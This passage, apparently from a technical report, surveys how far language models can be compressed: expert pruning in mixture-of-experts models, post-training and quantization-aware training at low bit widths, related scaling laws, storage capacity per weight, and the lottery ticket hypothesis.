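Jha also tried keeping the experts whose contribution to coding was largest relative to their contribution to general text. The resulting model scored 0.201 on HumanEval+, lower than the 0.311 scored by a model that kept a random half of the experts. The rule removes experts that matter equally for all text, including those that handle syntax and formatting, and a coding model needs those experts too.

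A second model, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, also kept its coding scores after losing half its experts, but only when a different method was used to rank them. Ranking by routing mass (equivalent to gate mass) gave 0.890 on HumanEval+, within the noise of the full model's 0.927, while REAP gave 0.762. With only a quarter of the experts left, REAP was the best method on Qwen but scored zero on Gemma, and routing mass broke Qwen. Jha has no explanation for the reversal. An engineer therefore can't know how much of a new model is removable without trying several methods and testing the pruned models on the real task.

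Some of the damage can be repaired. Jha trained the smallest Qwen version on answers from the full model, adjusting the router and shared parts but leaving the surviving experts unchanged. This took under three hours on one desktop machine and raised the HumanEval+ score from 0.787 to 0.841 and the MBPP+ score from 0.659 to 0.685.

### Pruning and quantization at equal memory

An engineer who needs a smaller model can also keep all the experts and quantize their weights. Jha compared quantization with pruning on the Qwen model at similar sizes.

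| Memory | Version | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0 GB | All experts, 2-bit format IQ2_M | 0.896 | 0.730 |
| 13.3 GB | Half the experts, 5 bits | 0.915 | 0.749 |
| 13.5 GB | All experts, 2-bit format Q2_K | 0.848 | 0.754 |
| 17.1 GB | All experts, 3 bits | 0.890 | 0.775 |
| 19.75 GB | Half the experts, 8 bits | 0.896 | 0.728 |
| 22.3 GB | All experts, 4 bits | 0.884 | 0.759 |

Quantization is better than pruning when the full model fits at 3 bits or more. The 3-bit full model is smaller than the 8-bit pruned one, matches it on HumanEval+ within the noise, and beats it by 4.8 points on MBPP+. Jha finds that pruning is better when the full model would have to go below 3 bits. The 5-bit pruned model beats the Q2_K version of the full model by 6.7 points on HumanEval+.

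The evidence for pruning's advantage below 3 bits is weak. It comes from only one of the two 2-bit formats and one of the two benchmarks, and the pruned model's lead over IQ2_M is within the noise. Jha also gave several versions one chance to repair each failed answer after seeing the test it failed. The 13 GB full model then solved 86.0% of all problems, and the 38 GB 8-bit version solved 85.8%. The version with a quarter of its experts scored 6.5 points lower than the 13 GB model, though it also used less memory.

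Better pruning recipes narrowed the gap for that smallest version but didn't close it. Using the full model's own outputs as calibration text raised its HumanEval+ score from 0.787 to 0.817, and protecting the experts that general text uses most raised it to 0.829. The IQ2_M version of the full model scored 0.896.

The methods also work in combination. The full model would take up about 72 GB at 16 bits per weight. Removing half the experts and storing the remaining weights at 5 bits makes it more than five times smaller, with no drop on HumanEval+ and a loss of about two points on MBPP+.

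### Losses on general and reasoning tests

In other experiments, the protected ability also survived while others declined. In each row of this table, half the experts were removed and the calibration text was mainly code or software tasks.

| Model and method | Well preserved | Badly damaged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, REAP | Coding 0.558 → 0.541 | Multiple-choice questions 0.721 → 0.503 | Lasby and colleagues |
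| Kimi-K2, REAP | Coding 0.631 → 0.624; real software repairs 0.554 → 0.576 | Multiple-choice questions 0.780 → 0.643; tool use over several turns 0.355 → 0.164 | Lasby and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, HOPE | SWE-Bench Pro 41.8 → 42.3; school mathematics 92.2 → 94.2 | LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, 64.3 → 48.0 | Tseng and colleagues |

The Qwen3.5 model kept its score on long software tasks but lost a quarter of its score on short programming problems, so only some of its coding ability survived pruning. Its MMLU score also fell from 65.2 to 29.8, close to the 25 expected from guessing. That drop is harder to interpret because, in the same tests, the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B scored 26.7 on MMLU before pruning and 48.9 after losing half its experts. Pruning is unlikely to have taught it the material, so the test was probably also measuring something else, such as whether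 the model gave its answers in the expected form.

General calibration text protects general knowledge better. In *DPMA*, Irureta, Imaz and colleagues (2026) calibrated on ordinary web text and averaged scores on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing scores 34.4%. Removing half the experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its average from 72.0% to 61.4% with REAP and to 65.8% with their own method, which learns whether to delete each expert, merge its weights into another or pass its share of the routing to another. With three quarters removed, even their method scored only 51.5%. The best of the older methods again varied by model.

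But when pruning is calibrated on general text, specialized skills suffer. *Mosaic Pruning* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a "functional collapse" in mathematics and coding after calibration on a general corpus, because the procedure keeps experts that are moderately useful everywhere and discards specialists. Lasby and colleagues found that some models calibrated on web text could no longer solve any coding problems.

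The calibration text can matter more than the amount of pruning. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) deleted half the neurons inside Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts. The pruned model, the same size in both cases, scored 4.0% on MBPP when they calibrated with text from eleven domains and 66.8% when they used only the five domains that involve writing out an answer.

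### Why the losses are uneven

Sara Hooker and colleagues reported in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) that pruning image classifiers barely changed their overall accuracy, but the added errors fell heavily on a small set of images, many of them unusual or hard for people to label. Average accuracy hides this kind of loss because rare examples contribute little to it.

Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, found a related problem in multilingual models. Calibrating the pruning on German text, for example, keeps a model's perplexity on German low but doesn't consistently improve its performance on German tasks. Pruning preserved language-specific features better than the features shared across languages, which the model needs for knowledge and reasoning. An earlier version of the paper (2024) also found that pruning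 does not reliably keep language-specific neurons that rarely activate.

An engineer could cleanly keep one ability and delete the others if each had its own neurons. Neurons do specialize by domain, but domains also share many of them. Zhou and colleagues identified the 6.25% of expert neurons that contribute most in each domain. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, and samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance. One expert typically holds neurons for several domains.

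Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied how tasks share neurons in small networks. Each network learned to tell whether the number of ones in certain positions of a string was odd or even, with extra bits indicating which positions to count. The researchers chose two separate tasks, deleted the neurons that mattered least to one, and tested the network on the other. Often, even after they had pruned as much as the first task allowed, a little more training recovered some of the performance on the second. The tasks separated cleanly in only some networks, depending on the random starting point.

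Extra training with a penalty that pushes whole neurons toward zero made the separation much cleaner. The tasks are artificial, so the degree of overlap may differ in a language model, but Zhou and colleagues' counts suggest that overlap is common there too.

### How perplexity and single benchmarks mislead

Perplexity is the most common measure in pruning research. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

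When a model is tested on existing text, it predicts each token from the real tokens before it, so a bad prediction doesn't change the text it continues from. When it writes an answer, it has to continue from its own mistakes. Suppose a pruned model has a 1% chance at each token of an error it can't recover from. It will finish a 200-token program without such an error only 13% of the time, since 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, though its predictions on existing text may look fine on average.

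Jha found an extreme case in which deleting a random half of the Qwen model's experts improved its perplexity on code from 5.38 to 4.82 but lowered its HumanEval+ score from 0.890 to 0.311. The pruned model repeated itself when it wrote freely. Perplexity also depends heavily on how the text is formatted. On the same conversations, the unpruned Gemma model's perplexity was 12.2 for the bare text and 170.8 with the markers that normally separate chat messages.

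Perplexity can also overstate what a model has lost. Jha's repair training cut the smallest Qwen version's perplexity on general chat from 30.9 to 9.4 without restoring any deleted expert, so missing knowledge can't account for all of the rise in perplexity after pruning.

Multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness, because the model usually only has to give the right option a higher probability than the others. Lasby and colleagues compared REAP with a method that merges similar experts. When each method halved the number of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the merged model scored higher on multiple-choice questions (0.542 against 0.503). But on a creative-writing benchmark, it scored 0.008 and the REAP version scored 0.718.

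A benchmark that requires real output can still miss a loss if it is too small or too narrow. The 95% interval for Jha's half-size model on HumanEval+ runs from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 4.3, so a modest loss is possible even though none was detected. Testing on HumanEval+ alone would also have missed the drop on MBPP+.

### When a narrow specialist is enough

Many of these losses don't matter to a person who wants one thing from a model. A programmer may not care that a coding assistant has become worse at general conversation. For that programmer, about half of Jha's Qwen model is removable, if losing a few points on MBPP+ is acceptable. Michaud and colleagues add that narrow systems may be safer, since they could have fewer dangerous abilities and be easier to understand.

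The same argument applies to misuse. Someone who wants help with a single harmful task doesn't need the model's other abilities, and a smaller model runs on cheaper hardware. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that methods like theirs could lower the barriers to harmful uses. Pruning a model for a harmless purpose also doesn't reliably remove its harmful abilities if those share neurons with the abilities the engineer keeps.

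A specialist model still has to keep much of the general machinery, as Jha's failed attempt to keep only coding-specific experts showed. It may also be hard to produce without first training a broader model. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks on a difficult task together with its simpler components, and 27 of them learned the difficult task. When they trained another 40 on the difficult task alone, none learned it.

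## How few bits per weight does a trained model need?

Most trained language models work nearly as well at about 4 bits per weight as at 16. Going much lower usually requires rounding the weights during training as well as afterward. In Jha's tests, quantization did better than pruning at equal memory as long as the full model fit within the memory limit at 3 bits or more per weight. Several developers now train their models for 4 bits before release, so users of those models can't get the same memory saving again.

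### Rounding to a grid

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a short list, called a grid. Weights vary in size from one part of a network to another, so the engineer first divides a group of weights by a scale factor that fits the largest one to the end of the grid. A simple 4-bit grid consists of the whole numbers from −7 to 7. For a weight w,

s = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 7

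q = w / s, rounded to the nearest whole number

restored weight = s × q

Take a group of four weights: 0.70, −0.32, 0.18 and 0.04. The scale factor is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1.

| Weight | Divided by 0.1 | Stored as | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| −0.32 | −3.2 | −3 | −0.3 | 0.02 |
| 0.18 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |

The computer stores four small integers and one scale factor. No error can exceed half the scale factor, or 0.05 here.

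Now suppose the first weight is 7.0 instead of 0.70. This outlier raises the scale factor to 1, and the other three weights all round to zero. Outliers are a central difficulty of 4-bit formats because only 16 values are available, as VentureBeat's *Nvidia researchers unlock 4-bit LLM training that matches 8-bit performance* explains.

The usual remedy is to give each small block of weights its own scale factor, so that an outlier reduces precision only in its own block. The two main 4-bit formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, use blocks of 32 and 16 values. Both have a grid from −6 to 6, according to *Four Over Six* (2025), a paper on choosing better scale factors. Each block's scale factor adds 8 bits, so MXFP4 uses 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight and NVFP4 uses 4 + 8/16 = 4.5. Besides its smaller blocks, NVFP4 has the advantage of finer scale factors. MXFP4's can only be powers of two, which are quick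 to apply but coarse. *QATFactory* (2026), which describes software for training models to run at low precision, explains both formats.

Activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, are harder to round than weights. They include the few very large features that Wanda's scores were designed to handle.

### What 4 bits save in memory and time

A model with 70 billion weights takes 70 × 16 / 8 = 140 GB at 16 bits per weight and 35 GB at 4 bits. NVFP4's scale factors raise the 4-bit figure to about 39 GB.

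Actual savings are often smaller. *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4*, a compressed model's page by Hugging Face user bernhardbrieger, reports that the weights shrink from 55.56 GB to 20.59 GB, a factor of 2.7. At 4.5 bits per weight throughout, they would take under 16 GB, so some parts must have stayed at higher precision.

Fewer bits also make a model faster when the chip spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, as it does when serving one user or a few at once. In *1-Bit Wonder*, Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) timed a single large matrix multiplication for one token and found it 3.7 times as fast with 4-bit weights as with 16-bit ones. There was no speed-up with 256 tokens at a time. Arithmetic takes up most of the time with that many tokens, and the 4-bit weights didn't reduce it because the software expanded them back to 16 bits before multiplying.

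To speed up the arithmetic itself, the chip has to multiply 4-bit activations by 4-bit weights. NVIDIA's GB300 has a peak 4-bit rate six times its peak 16-bit rate, according to *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training*, Thinking Machines Lab's November 2026 account of training its model Inkling 2 Small.

### Rounding after training and during it

Engineers can round at three points, and the savings differ.

| Method | What the engineer rounds | Storage and inference savings | Training savings |
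|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training quantization | The finished weights | Yes | None |
| Quantization-aware training | A temporary copy of the weights at every training step | Yes | None, and each step takes slightly more work |
| Low-precision training | Weights, activations and often gradients at every step | Yes | Yes, if the chip supports the format |

Post-training quantization takes the least compute of the quantization methods. The simplest version rounds every weight to the nearest grid value. GPTQ, a widely used method, works like SparseGPT. It runs sample text through the model and adjusts the weights it hasn't yet rounded to compensate for the errors from rounding the others.

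Quantization-aware training lets the network adapt to the grid. At each step, the program

1. makes a rounded copy of the weights,
2. runs the text through the rounded copy and measures the error,
3. computes how each weight should change, treating the rounding as if it hadn't happened, and
4. applies the change to the original, unrounded weights.

Keeping the unrounded weights matters because most updates are much smaller than the gap between neighboring grid values. If the program stored only rounded weights, it would round most updates away.

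Maskey and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, report that post-training quantization methods remain competitive down to about 4 bits and get rapidly worse below that. They also cite evidence that rounding to fewer than 8 bits, which includes 4, can noticeably harm some abilities, such as following instructions.

### A law for the added loss

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, asked how the damage from post-training quantization depends on a model's size and training. They trained language models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, rounded the weights with GPTQ, and fitted this formula:

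δ = C × (D^a / N^b) × exp(−P / c)

- δ is the loss that rounding adds. Loss here is the logarithm of perplexity, so adding 0.05 to the loss raises perplexity by about 5%.
- D is the number of training tokens.
- N is the number of parameters, leaving out the vocabulary tables.
- P is the number of bits per weight after rounding.
- C, a, b and c are fitted constants: C = 0.0598, a = 0.5068, b = 0.3439 and c = 0.5907.

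The paper's table labels the last constant only as γ, but its position suggests that it is the constant for P. The fit also includes an offset that the printed formula omits, so the constants are more useful for ratios than for absolute values.

If training tokens rise tenfold and nothing else changes, δ grows by a factor of 10^0.5068, or about 3.2. Suppose rounding to 4 bits adds 0.05 to the loss of a model trained on 1 trillion tokens. After 10 trillion tokens, the same rounding would add 0.16, which raises perplexity by 17% instead of 5%. For a model ten times larger trained on the same text, the added loss would be smaller by a factor of about 2.2.

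Bits have a much stronger effect. Each extra bit divides δ by e^(1/0.5907), or about 5.4. A tenfold increase in tokens multiplies δ by about 3.2, so cancelling it would take only 0.5907 × ln 3.2 ≈ 0.7 more bits per weight. The law therefore implies that heavier training leaves fewer bits to remove, but the number falls gradually. If 12 of a model's 16 bits were removable before, about 11.3 would be removable after ten times as much training.

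At very low precision, more training can make the rounded model worse. As tokens increase, ordinary loss falls more slowly while δ keeps rising, and eventually δ rises faster than ordinary loss falls. Kumar and colleagues calculate that reaching this point at 8 bits would take an unrealistic amount of text. For models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, the damage becomes noticeable at around 5 bits and dominates below that. Developers do train small models this heavily. Llama-3-8B saw about 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the roughly 20 that make the best use of training compute.

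It is unclear how the law applies to mixture-of-experts models. By the figures in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the smaller of the report's two models was trained on about 110 tokens for each of its 284 billion parameters, or about 2,500 for each of the 13 billion that process a given token. Kumar and colleagues tested only dense models, so their data can't show which ratio matters.

### Token counts or learning rates?

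The main challenge to this law concerns the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it toward the end of training so that the weights settle. Kumar and colleagues used a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually over the whole run.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that the falling learning rate causes most of the damage from rounding that Kumar and colleagues attributed to the number of training tokens. They rounded the weights of hundreds of checkpoints from six families of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The clearest case is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers held the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens. The damage from rounding rose early in that period, then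 stayed almost level until they lowered the rate, when it rose sharply.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and lowered the rate at different points between about 10 and 100 billion tokens. The damage was about the same each time. They also reran Kumar and colleagues' experiment with two schedules. With the cosine schedule, they got the same result as Kumar and colleagues. When they held the rate constant and lowered it only at the end, the damage grew more slowly with tokens at 70 million parameters and didn't grow at 160 million.

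Curvature may explain this. As in Optimal Brain Damage, an error of size e in a weight adds roughly ½ × h × e² to the loss, where h is the curvature. In the 160-million-parameter model, total curvature stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the rate fell. A lower rate lets the weights settle into a narrower valley, where the same rounding error raises the loss more.

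Kumar and colleagues had tried a second learning-rate schedule on their smallest model and found the same growth in damage. But that schedule also lowered the rate steadily through the run, so the test couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

The newer evidence covers much larger models and much longer training, and it is a strong reason not to extrapolate the exponent of 0.5 to trillions of tokens. Training length still has some effect, though. The damage grew with tokens at 70 million parameters, and it rose slightly even at a constant learning rate. A 2025 law for quantization-aware training by Chen and colleagues also includes a penalty that grows with tokens. A low learning rate doesn't fully explain the damage either, since in one comparison the cosine schedule gave both lower loss and less damage than the alternative.

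Developers can control the learning rate, which affects how much capacity can be removed. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that a higher peak rate could give the same loss before rounding and less damage from rounding. Averaging several checkpoints from a constant-rate run gave a better 3-bit model than lowering the rate during training did. Most developers still lower the rate because it improves the unrounded model, so the models people download are usually at the stage of training when rounding damages them most.

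Later training stages also affect how much rounding harms a model. In SmolLM3, training on longer texts made 3-bit rounding less harmful, and a stage that taught general reasoning made it much more harmful.

### One-bit weights

Maskey and colleagues tested how far quantization-aware training can reduce the number of bits per weight. They trained three models that each take up about 7.8 GB of memory: one with 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, one with 12 billion at 4 bits and one with 31 billion at 1 bit. Each weight in the 1-bit model takes one of two values, multiplied by a scale factor shared by each block of 64 weights, which brings the total to 1.25 bits per weight. They chose the grid values by k-means clustering, which places them where the weights are most concentrated instead of spacing them evenly.

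| | 4B at 16 bits | 12B at 4 bits | 31B at 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| MBPP, short Python problems | 19.0 | 26.4 | 30.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| Tokens per second, one user | 88.8 | 79.3 | 60.7 |
| Training compute, relative to the first | 1 | 3 | 7.8 |

The 1-bit model did best on nine of twelve benchmarks and the 4-bit model on the other three. The 16-bit model came last on all twelve.

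The result fits a formula. Following Kumar and colleagues, the team treated a model with N low-precision weights as equivalent to a smaller model with N × (1 − exp(−P/3.32)) full-precision weights, where P is again bits per weight. By this formula, the 31 billion 1-bit weights are equivalent to about 9.7 billion full-precision weights, the 12 billion 4-bit weights to about 8.7 billion, and the 4 billion 16-bit weights to about 4.0 billion. The 1-bit model comes out ahead because, although each of its weights is equivalent to less than a third of a full-precision weight, the same memory holds nearly eight times as many of them as 16-bit weights.

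That doesn't mean 15 of every 16 bits in an existing model can be removed. The 1-bit model took nearly eight times as much training compute as the 16-bit one, according to the last row of the table, which uses the 6ND formula and assumes all three models saw the same 150 billion tokens. Quantization-aware training doesn't reduce that compute. The team also didn't train a 31-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, so the experiment can't show how much ability is lost by using 1-bit weights.

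The 1-bit model was also lightly trained, with about five tokens per parameter. If heavier training does fill the weights' capacity, 1-bit weights should fill first, and 4-bit weights might do better in a test at hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter.

### Training at 4 bits

The best precision depends on which resource is scarce. Maskey and colleagues held memory fixed and found that fewer bits were generally better. Kumar and colleagues held training compute fixed, assuming that the compute used by an operation is proportional to its bits, and estimated that 7 or 8 bits is best for any amount of compute. They also estimated that a model below 4 bits would have to be more than four times as large to make up for the rounding.

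In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim that the best precision is the same for any budget. They argue that low-precision training leaves an error that neither more parameters nor more tokens can remove. Their example is a network with one weight, which is rounded to a whole number but has an ideal value of ¼. The loss is the squared distance between the rounded weight and ¼, so the best rounded value is 0, with a loss of 1/16. While the rounded weight is 0, training pushes the underlying weight upward until it rounds to 1. Training then pushes the underlying weight back down three times as hard. The rounded weight keeps cycling through 1, 0, 0, 0, so the average loss is 3/16 however long training lasts.

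This leftover error is small in a large model, but it doesn't shrink as the compute budget grows, while the other sources of loss do, so the best precision rises with compute. Kim and colleagues calculate that developers should switch the forward pass from 4 to 8 bits at about 10²⁰ FLOP, and the backward pass at about 5 × 10²², assuming that 4-bit arithmetic is 3 times as fast as 16-bit, and 8-bit is 1.8 times as fast as 16-bit. By the 6ND formula, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model took about 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain, far beyond both points. But the law comes from models with at most 0.9 billion parameters. Also, the GB300's peak rate for 4-bit arithmetic is 3 times its 8-bit rate, compared with about 1.7 times in the calculation, which would move both switches to larger budgets.

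NVIDIA's own large models give a more favorable picture of 4-bit training.

| Model trained in NVFP4 | Loss above 16-bit training | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model with 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Under 1.2% | *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* |
| Mixture of experts, 3 billion active parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Under 0.81% | *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* |
| Mixture of experts, 8 billion active parameters | Under 0.6% | *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* |
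| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Under 0.4% on average | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |

The first two rows come from *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), which compares training recipes. The third comes from *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), which also found comparable scores on practical tasks. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives only an estimate for the largest model, without a full comparison. The developers switched the run to 16 bits at three points, trained for another 74 billion tokens each time, and measured how much the loss improved.

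Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. By that rough guide, closing a 0.4% gap in loss would take about 8% more training compute, and closing a 1.2% gap about 27% more. A percentage gap that shrinks in larger models suggests that its permanent part is small, but it doesn't refute Kim and colleagues, because their law also includes errors that shrink with scale. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* also reports that the gap widened as the learning rate fell at the end of training, which fits the findings of Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues.

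None of these models uses 4 bits everywhere. In the two models in the first rows of the table, the last 15% of the network stayed at 16 bits. Thinking Machines Lab used 4 bits only in the expert layers and only in the forward pass, with 8 bits in the backward pass. Compared with training at 8 bits throughout, this cut the wall-clock time of pretraining by only about 8% and of reinforcement learning by about 20%, even though the chip's peak speed is three times as high at 4 bits as at 8.

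Kim and colleagues would instead keep the higher precision for the forward pass, because the backward pass does two thirds of the arithmetic and, in their tests, 4-bit rounding did less harm there than in the forward pass. Thinking Machines Lab was more worried about bias in the backward pass, because errors in one direction build up over many steps. A 4-bit forward pass also yields a model ready to run at 4 bits.

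Training at 4 bits doesn't lower the 6ND count, which matters for laws that set thresholds in operations.

### Models that already ship at 4 bits

A developer who trains for 4 bits has already used most of the saving from quantization by the time the model comes out. OpenAI did this with its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, releasing them in MXFP4, which NVIDIA called an industry first. Several of the largest open models since then have followed:

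- DeepSeek trained the expert weights of DeepSeek-V4, which has up to 1.6 trillion parameters, for MXFP4 after pretraining.
- Moonshot AI used quantization-aware training for Kimi K3 from supervised fine-tuning onward, with MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations, according to NVIDIA's model card.
- NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron 3 Super in NVFP4 on up to 25 trillion tokens, as *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes, and used the same recipe for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

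According to the summary in *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. It would take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits per weight, but takes up about 1.5 TB at 4.25 bits. Moonshot AI has already made this saving, so anyone who expects to shrink the model fourfold, as they might a 16-bit model with as many parameters, would be counting it twice.

The practice isn't universal. The Qwen3.8 model above was released at 16 bits per weight, and a hobbyist with one gaming graphics card compressed it by a factor of 2.7.

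Weights can also be compressed below 4 bits. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) describes how to run DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a laptop with 24 GB of memory by recompressing its 4-bit experts to between 2 and 4 bits and leaving most of the model on disk. The developers chose the number of bits for each layer by comparing the layer's output before and after recompression, which measures how much rounding disturbs the model but not how much ability it loses. Even if 2 bits worked perfectly, going from 4 bits to 2 would shrink the weights twofold, compared with fourfold for going from 16 bits to 4.

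### How much information a weight holds

A weight stored in b bits can't hold more than b bits of information. Knowing how much information a trained model contains would therefore give the size of the smallest file that could preserve all of it. Two estimates of that amount come from training models on data whose information content is known exactly.

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much factual knowledge language models store per parameter. They invented large numbers of people, gave each one random attributes such as a birthplace and an employer, and wrote their biographies. A birthplace drawn at random from 200 cities, for example, carries log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. After training models on the biographies, they used the models' predictions to calculate how many bits of these facts the weights must hold, and divided by the number of parameters.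 The result peaked at about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of model sizes when training presented each fact about 1,000 times, and was about 1 bit with 100 presentations.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues trained models on strings of random tokens, which a model can predict only by memorizing them. A random token from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries 11 bits. If the trained model's predictions make it possible to encode that token in 4 bits, the model has stored the other 7. As the researchers added more strings, the total stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the figure only from about 3.5 to 3.8.

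The two numbers differ partly because the first counts facts a model can produce when prompted, while the second counts any memorized text. For a model with 70 billion weights, they come to 17.5 GB and 31.5 GB. The second is close to the 35 GB the model takes up at 4 bits per weight, which may be part of why rounding the weights gets harder at around 4 bits.

These estimates also help explain the 1-bit result. If a 16-bit weight holds at most about 3.6 bits of information, most of its storage is unused, and 4 billion such weights hold at most about 14 billion bits. The 31 billion weights at 1.25 bits each could hold up to 39 billion bits, though nobody has measured how much of that capacity training can use.

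But the estimates of 2 and 3.6 bits per weight are maximums, which the researchers reached by training models on artificial data until the models could store no more. They don't prove that a given model needs that many bits. A model that has seen less data for its size may hold much less information, and could in principle fit in a smaller file. The estimates also don't show how much of the stored information a particular task requires.

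Practical methods can also fail well above the theoretical minimum. Allen-Zhu and Li found that in a model filled to its capacity of 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, rounding the weights to 8 bits preserved all the knowledge. Rounding them to 4 bits left only about 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter, although 4 bits are enough in principle to hold 2.

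## Could the smaller network have been trained from the start?

The smaller network could often have been trained from the start, but nobody knows how to find it without a lot of compute. Researchers have shown that some image classifiers contain small subnetworks that reach full accuracy when trained alone, but they found these subnetworks by training the full network first, often ten times or more. Language models can also be trained with many of their weights missing. When text is plentiful, this produces a smaller final model for about the same training compute. Large reductions in training compute have appeared only when researchers trained models repeatedly on a small amount of text, and they depend on hardware that can skip the missing weights.

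### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Researchers who trained pruned networks from fresh random weights usually got lower accuracy, so even if a trained network works with 10% of its weights, training the other 90% may not be wasteful. Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that the pruned networks had the wrong starting values.

Take a network f(x; θ) whose weights start at random values θ₀. Training brings it to its lowest validation loss (its loss on examples held out from training) at step j, with test accuracy a. Now let m be a pruning mask of ones and zeros, as in SparseGPT. The smaller network f(x; m ⊙ θ₀), trained alone on the same data, reaches its lowest validation loss at step j′ with accuracy a′. The hypothesis is that some mask exists for which

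- j′ ≤ j, so the small network learns at least as fast,
- a′ ≥ a, so it is at least as accurate, and
- m contains far fewer ones than θ has weights.

Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket. They looked for tickets with iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Give the network random weights θ₀ and save a copy.
2. Train it to the end.
3. Delete the surviving weights with the smallest absolute values, typically 20% of them.
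4. Reset every remaining weight to its value in θ₀.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is small enough, then train the result.

Ordinary pruning with retraining skips step 4 and continues from the trained values.

They tested small image classifiers, one on handwritten digits and three on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. This table gives accuracy at the training step with the lowest validation loss.

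| Network | Weights | Share kept in the most accurate ticket | Gain over the full network | Smallest share that still matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet, digits | 266,000 | 13.5% | 0.3 points | 3.6% |
| Conv-2, photographs | 4.3 million | 4.6% | 3.4 points | about 2% |
| Conv-4, photographs | 2.4 million | 11.1% | 3.5 points | about 2% |
| Conv-6, photographs | 1.7 million | 26.4% | 3.3 points | about 2% |

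The control experiment kept each ticket's mask but started with new random weights. With 21% of Lenet's weights left, the ticket reached its lowest validation loss 2.5 times as fast as the version with new weights, and was half a percentage point more accurate. So the mask alone doesn't explain the result. The tickets' weights didn't start near their final values either, since they moved further during training than the other weights.

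### What the search costs

Removing 20% of the remaining weights each round leaves 0.8ⁿ of the original weights after n rounds. Ten rounds leave 10.7%, so it takes ten full training runs to reach about 90% sparsity and one more to train the resulting ticket.

Later rounds would take less arithmetic on hardware that could skip every deleted weight. If arithmetic is proportional to the number of weights, the first round takes as much as one full training run, the second 0.8 and the third 0.64, and all ten add up to about 4.5. Training the ticket instead of the full network then saves 0.89 of a run, so someone must train the same ticket five times to save as much arithmetic as the search used. On a chip that processes the zeros anyway, the search takes ten full runs and training the ticket saves no arithmetic.

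Frankle and Carbin's method meant training a network 15 or more times in a row, so they left out ImageNet, the photographs that AlexNet learned from. Pruning to the target size in one step needs only one full run, but the tickets it finds are larger and less accurate. It still can't save compute on a single model, because the ticket is known only after the full run.

The search hasn't become much shorter since. In *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026) found tickets in Bayesian neural networks, which store a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single number. They used 20 rounds of training and pruning, and note that this slow process is still necessary.

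### Why larger networks needed rewinding

The original procedure failed on larger networks. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) reports that tickets reset to their starting weights did no better in these networks than the same masks with new random weights. The procedure worked when Frankle and colleagues reset the weights to their values from slightly later in training, which they call rewinding.

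| Network | Full accuracy | Ticket from starting weights | Same mask, fresh weights | Rewinding point that restores full accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, digits | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% | Start of training |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% | About 0.8% of training |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% | About 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% | About 5.5% |

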